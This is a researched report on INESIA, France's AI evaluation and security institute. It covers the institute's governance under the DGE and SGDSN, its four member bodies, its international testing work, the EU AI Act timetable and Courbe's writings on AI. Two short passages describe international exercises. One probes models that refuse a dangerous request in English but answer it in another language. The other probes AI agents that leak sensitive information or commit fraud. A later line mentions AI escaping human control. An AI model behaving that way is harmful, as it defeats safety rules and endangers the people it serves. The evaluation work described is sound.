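The DGE jointly leads INESIA, France's national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, with the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister. The DGE also helps apply the EU's AI Act. Courbe writes about AI mainly as a question of competitiveness and sovereignty, but he has also addressed its risks. In *Maîtriser le numérique pour rester souverains*, an article published in May 2026, he gave cyber threats and the manipulation of information as examples of what INESIA should assess.

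### Four existing bodies under one name

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, days before the Paris summit. Indiplomacy quoted her as saying that it would help people understand AI models and use them with confidence. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), its mission is to bring together the main national bodies already specialising in the field. There are four of them:

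- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, protects the state and critical companies against attacks on their computer systems.
- Inria does research on how to evaluate AI.
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, has specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations, in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics.
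- PEReN, the digital regulation centre, gives regulators technical help.

INESIA has no legal personality, as an Inria manager explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). So it cannot hire staff or sign contracts in its own name, and a company that wants to submit a model for testing has to deal with one of its members. It is closer to a joint work programme than to an institute with its own building and scientists.

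This also makes its cost hard to establish, because its spending passes through the members' budgets. LNE mentions support from France 2030 but gives no amount. The nearest published figure is €13.5 million for a research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, which Inria launched in September 2026 with France 2030 money, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The notice does not mention INESIA, but Inria had said in 2025 that it would lead a research programme on evaluation as part of the institute's work, so this is very probably that programme.

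According to the DGE's 2025 activity report, INESIA has three main tasks. The first is to support regulators. If a law requires an AI system to be robust, inspectors need to know what to measure and what result counts as a failure. The second is to analyse systemic risks, meaning harm that could spread through society or the economy as many people use AI. The third is to evaluate how reliable AI systems are and how well they perform. Inria says this includes comparing systems and writing new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) where none exist, for example in French.

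LNE describes the second task differently, as "securing advanced models", which is narrower because it focuses on the most capable models rather than on everything people do with AI. The two descriptions may be meant for different audiences, but the choice between them affects how much of INESIA's effort goes to the dangers that led other countries to set up such institutes.

Inria says INESIA differs from its foreign counterparts mainly in its breadth. INESIA works within the framework of the AI Act and covers all the systems the Act regulates, not only generative or very advanced ones. Its tests should help check compliance with Articles 8 to 15, which set requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as transparency, robustness and cybersecurity. These rules can apply even to an ordinary program that sorts job applications.

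The institute was at most the first in the EU, since the United Kingdom had set up its own in 2023. The prime minister called it a first in Europe in his editorial for the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), but LNE's announcement lists the United Kingdom among the countries that France was joining.

### Who decides

The SGDSN answers to the prime minister and the DGE to the economy ministers, so neither can give the other orders, and they have to agree on INESIA's work. If they cannot, the question presumably goes to their ministers or the prime minister's staff. Courbe therefore has a say in INESIA's priorities but cannot set them alone.

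Each of the two leaders also has one of the four members in its own organisation. ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN. The government created PEReN in August 2020 to serve several ministries and regulators, and attached it to the DGE's director general, to whom it still reported in January 2026. PEReN also works with RegalIA, an Inria project that studies how platforms such as Amazon and Booking.com set prices and rank offers.

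The DGE also has links to LNE. The laboratory is a public body under the ministry responsible for industry, and one of the DGE's sub-directorates deals with standards, product regulation and metrology, the science of measurement. Guillaume Avrin, the AI coordinator when INESIA started, had come from LNE.

The DGE brings to the partnership its knowledge of the companies that build and buy AI, and of how European product rules and technical standards work. The SGDSN brings cyber defence, access to classified information and contacts with the armed forces and intelligence services. The two organisations already worked together on other security matters. In 2025 Chappaz told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE were all contributing to the update of the national strategic review, which sets out the threats France faces.

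Emmanuel Macron became more directly involved in AI security in autumn 2026, which probably strengthened the SGDSN's side. On 14 October he devoted a defence council to AI, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. The SGDSN prepares these councils, whereas the DGE normally has to rely on its minister to put its case. Macron also invited researchers, practitioners and industrialists to the Élysée on 9 November to discuss AI security, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

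### What INESIA has produced

INESIA's members published their first joint work within days of the launch. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025) analyses the cyber risks of AI. Inria, LNE and PEReN took part, as did two non-members, the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. Co-signers of the English version included German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies. Inria says it contributed through INESIA, but ANSSI led the analysis and must have started it well before the institute existed. The paper shows that the four bodies could already work together, but reveals little about what INESIA added.

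Inria also announced a public ranking of language models by their performance in French. Its partners were the AI coordinator's team, LNE, the supercomputing agency GENCI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. One of the tests uses questions from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam. The ranking could help a company choose a model, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the models are.

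Much of the other known work is international. France had belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes since its creation in November 2024, before it had an institute of its own, and INESIA became its contribution. France took part in two of the network's joint exercises in 2025:

- In February, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Developers do much of their safety work in English, so a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
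- In July, members turned to AI agents, which work through a task in several steps and can operate other software along the way. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the problems they examined.

Both exercises aimed to improve the tests themselves, so they were not a verdict on which models are safe.

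After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name, which drops the word "safety", suits INESIA fairly well because the French institute never limited itself to the dangers of the most advanced models.

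INESIA then wrote a post for the network's series on good evaluation practice, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting of the network in Seoul. In July 2026 the network published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In automated evaluation, software puts a large number of questions to a model and scores the answers, so nobody has to read each one. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but evaluators first have to decide what they want to find out and choose suitable tests, which the guide covers early on. INESIA's contribution to this collective document is unclear.

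INESIA seems to have taken almost two years to publish much under its own name. It released its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article presented the institute as part of a French attempt to gain influence in AI security while the country trails far behind the United States and China in building models. The DGE's January 2026 report still described INESIA's tasks in the future tense, as did Courbe in May. The delay is less surprising given that INESIA has no staff of its own and its members all have other jobs.

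### Should a promoter of AI help to lead its evaluation?

The DGE wants more companies to use AI, more investors to build data centres in France and more French start-ups to grow. Suppose INESIA tested a French company's model and found that it readily leaked personal data. Publishing the result would protect the model's users but hurt a company the DGE may be trying to help. Someone could soften the damage without falsifying anything, by testing a different model, choosing an easier test or publishing the result after an important sale.

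Defenders of the arrangement usually argue that evaluation creates trust, and that people adopt technology they trust. LNE calls public trust fundamental to the spread of AI, and the prime minister presented INESIA in the same terms. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute similarly links shared ways of understanding AI systems to confident adoption. The DGE has also seen a lack of rigorous testing hold back adoption in its "Challenges IA" programme.

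This is a good reason for the DGE to want competent evaluation in general, but a weaker reason to expect it to welcome bad news about a particular French company. That matters because users can trust a test only if French products can fail it.

INESIA's structure offers some protection. The SGDSN has no mission to promote AI companies and has good reason to want to know about security flaws. The members do the testing, and LNE and Inria would damage their own reputations if they hid a result. Karteek Alahari, who helps direct Inria's work on AI, calls the institute a neutral actor with a duty to work with everyone on the safety of models. But PEReN and LNE both have ties to the DGE or its ministry, and INESIA is not legally independent of its two leaders.

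Other countries have similar arrangements. The British institute is part of the ministry that promotes the technology industry, and its American counterpart belongs to the Department of Commerce. There is no known case of the DGE interfering with an evaluation. The best safeguard would probably be a rule requiring INESIA to publish its methods and results, whatever the results show. The Canadian post in the network's series similarly argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust their findings.

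### The EU AI Act

The DGE says it "contributes" to implementing the AI Act, which it considers a strategic asset because the law strengthens trust in AI developed for the European market and gives companies legal certainty. Enforcement falls to the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and to each country's designated authorities, which supervise most other AI systems. INESIA's role is to give such authorities tests and expertise, and it cannot fine anyone.

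The Act applies in stages. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate those models and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. The EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

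The postponement directly affects INESIA, because its tests should help to check the postponed requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The institute has more time to develop these tests, but companies have less reason to ask for them now.

The DGE has a smaller connection to work on how AI affects ordinary users. Its digital economy service includes the secretariat of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, an independent advisory council co-chaired by Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard. In November 2026 the council published a report on generative AI and vulnerability. According to CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, nearly half of the French population now regularly uses generative AI, and the report warns of risks in this fast-growing habit. Because the council is independent, its warnings do not represent the position of the DGE or of Courbe.

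### What Courbe has written about AI

Courbe signed two texts in 2026 that deal with AI. Both are official statements, which staff usually help to draft, so they are better evidence of the DGE's position than of Courbe's private opinions.

In his editorial for the DGE's activity report, published in January 2026, he called the faster spread of AI through the economy a major priority of the previous year. He cited the "Osez l'IA" plan and the doubling of AI use among small firms. He also wrote that the DGE was trying out a "sovereign" chatbot, testing commercial AI tools and helping staff to use them. He mentioned neither INESIA nor AI risk, although the report describes the institute twenty pages later. His views can't be inferred from this omission, because he also had to cover steel, space, climate policy and village shops in two pages.

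In the longer May article, Courbe argues that France cannot be secure or economically resilient if it depends too much on foreign digital technology, but admits that digital sovereignty is still vague and has no agreed criteria. He proposes three responses: mastering critical technologies, getting companies to adopt AI, and favouring European suppliers. Adopting AI can work against the first of these, because many AI tools run on foreign cloud services. To address this, he says companies should use several cloud providers. That would make it easier to leave one of them, but they could all still be non-European.

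Most of what Courbe writes about AI concerns adoption. He says, without giving a source, that AI can raise productivity by up to 30%. That figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to what an average company would gain. He describes a guarantee fund that would help firms with fewer than 250 employees borrow up to €200,000 over five years, with no repayments in the first year. His target is for 50% of small and medium-sized companies to use AI by 2030. The government's plan had set targets of 80% for these companies and 50% for very small ones, so Courbe either mixed up the two categories or was using a lower target that the government had not announced.

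Two other claims in the article are doubtful. Courbe writes that no European technology company is worth more than €100 billion, but ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, is worth several times that. He also lists critical infrastructure and cybersecurity among the subjects of recent laws, but Loupia reported in October that the Assemblée nationale had not debated the cybersecurity bill in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

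Courbe writes that regulation is "not a constraint, but a lever of competitiveness". He means that common European rules can protect users, give companies legal certainty and let smaller firms compete fairly with the largest platforms. He presents INESIA as an example of this approach, and writes that its job is to assess emerging AI risks, for example in cybersecurity or the manipulation of information, and to propose practical solutions.

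Both of his examples involve people using AI to do harm, and both fall within the SGDSN's traditional field. He does not discuss whether advanced systems could escape human control, but his list of examples is open-ended, so there is no basis for saying that he dismisses the possibility.

AI security was also the first of the four priorities that Courbe gave for France's 2026 presidency of the G7, the group of large advanced economies. France aimed to guarantee it by strengthening the tools that detect risks. The other three priorities were AI for smaller companies, the environmental impact of digital technology, and the protection of children online. The DGE had led the G7's digital work since January, which included coordinating the negotiations and defending the French position before the ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May.
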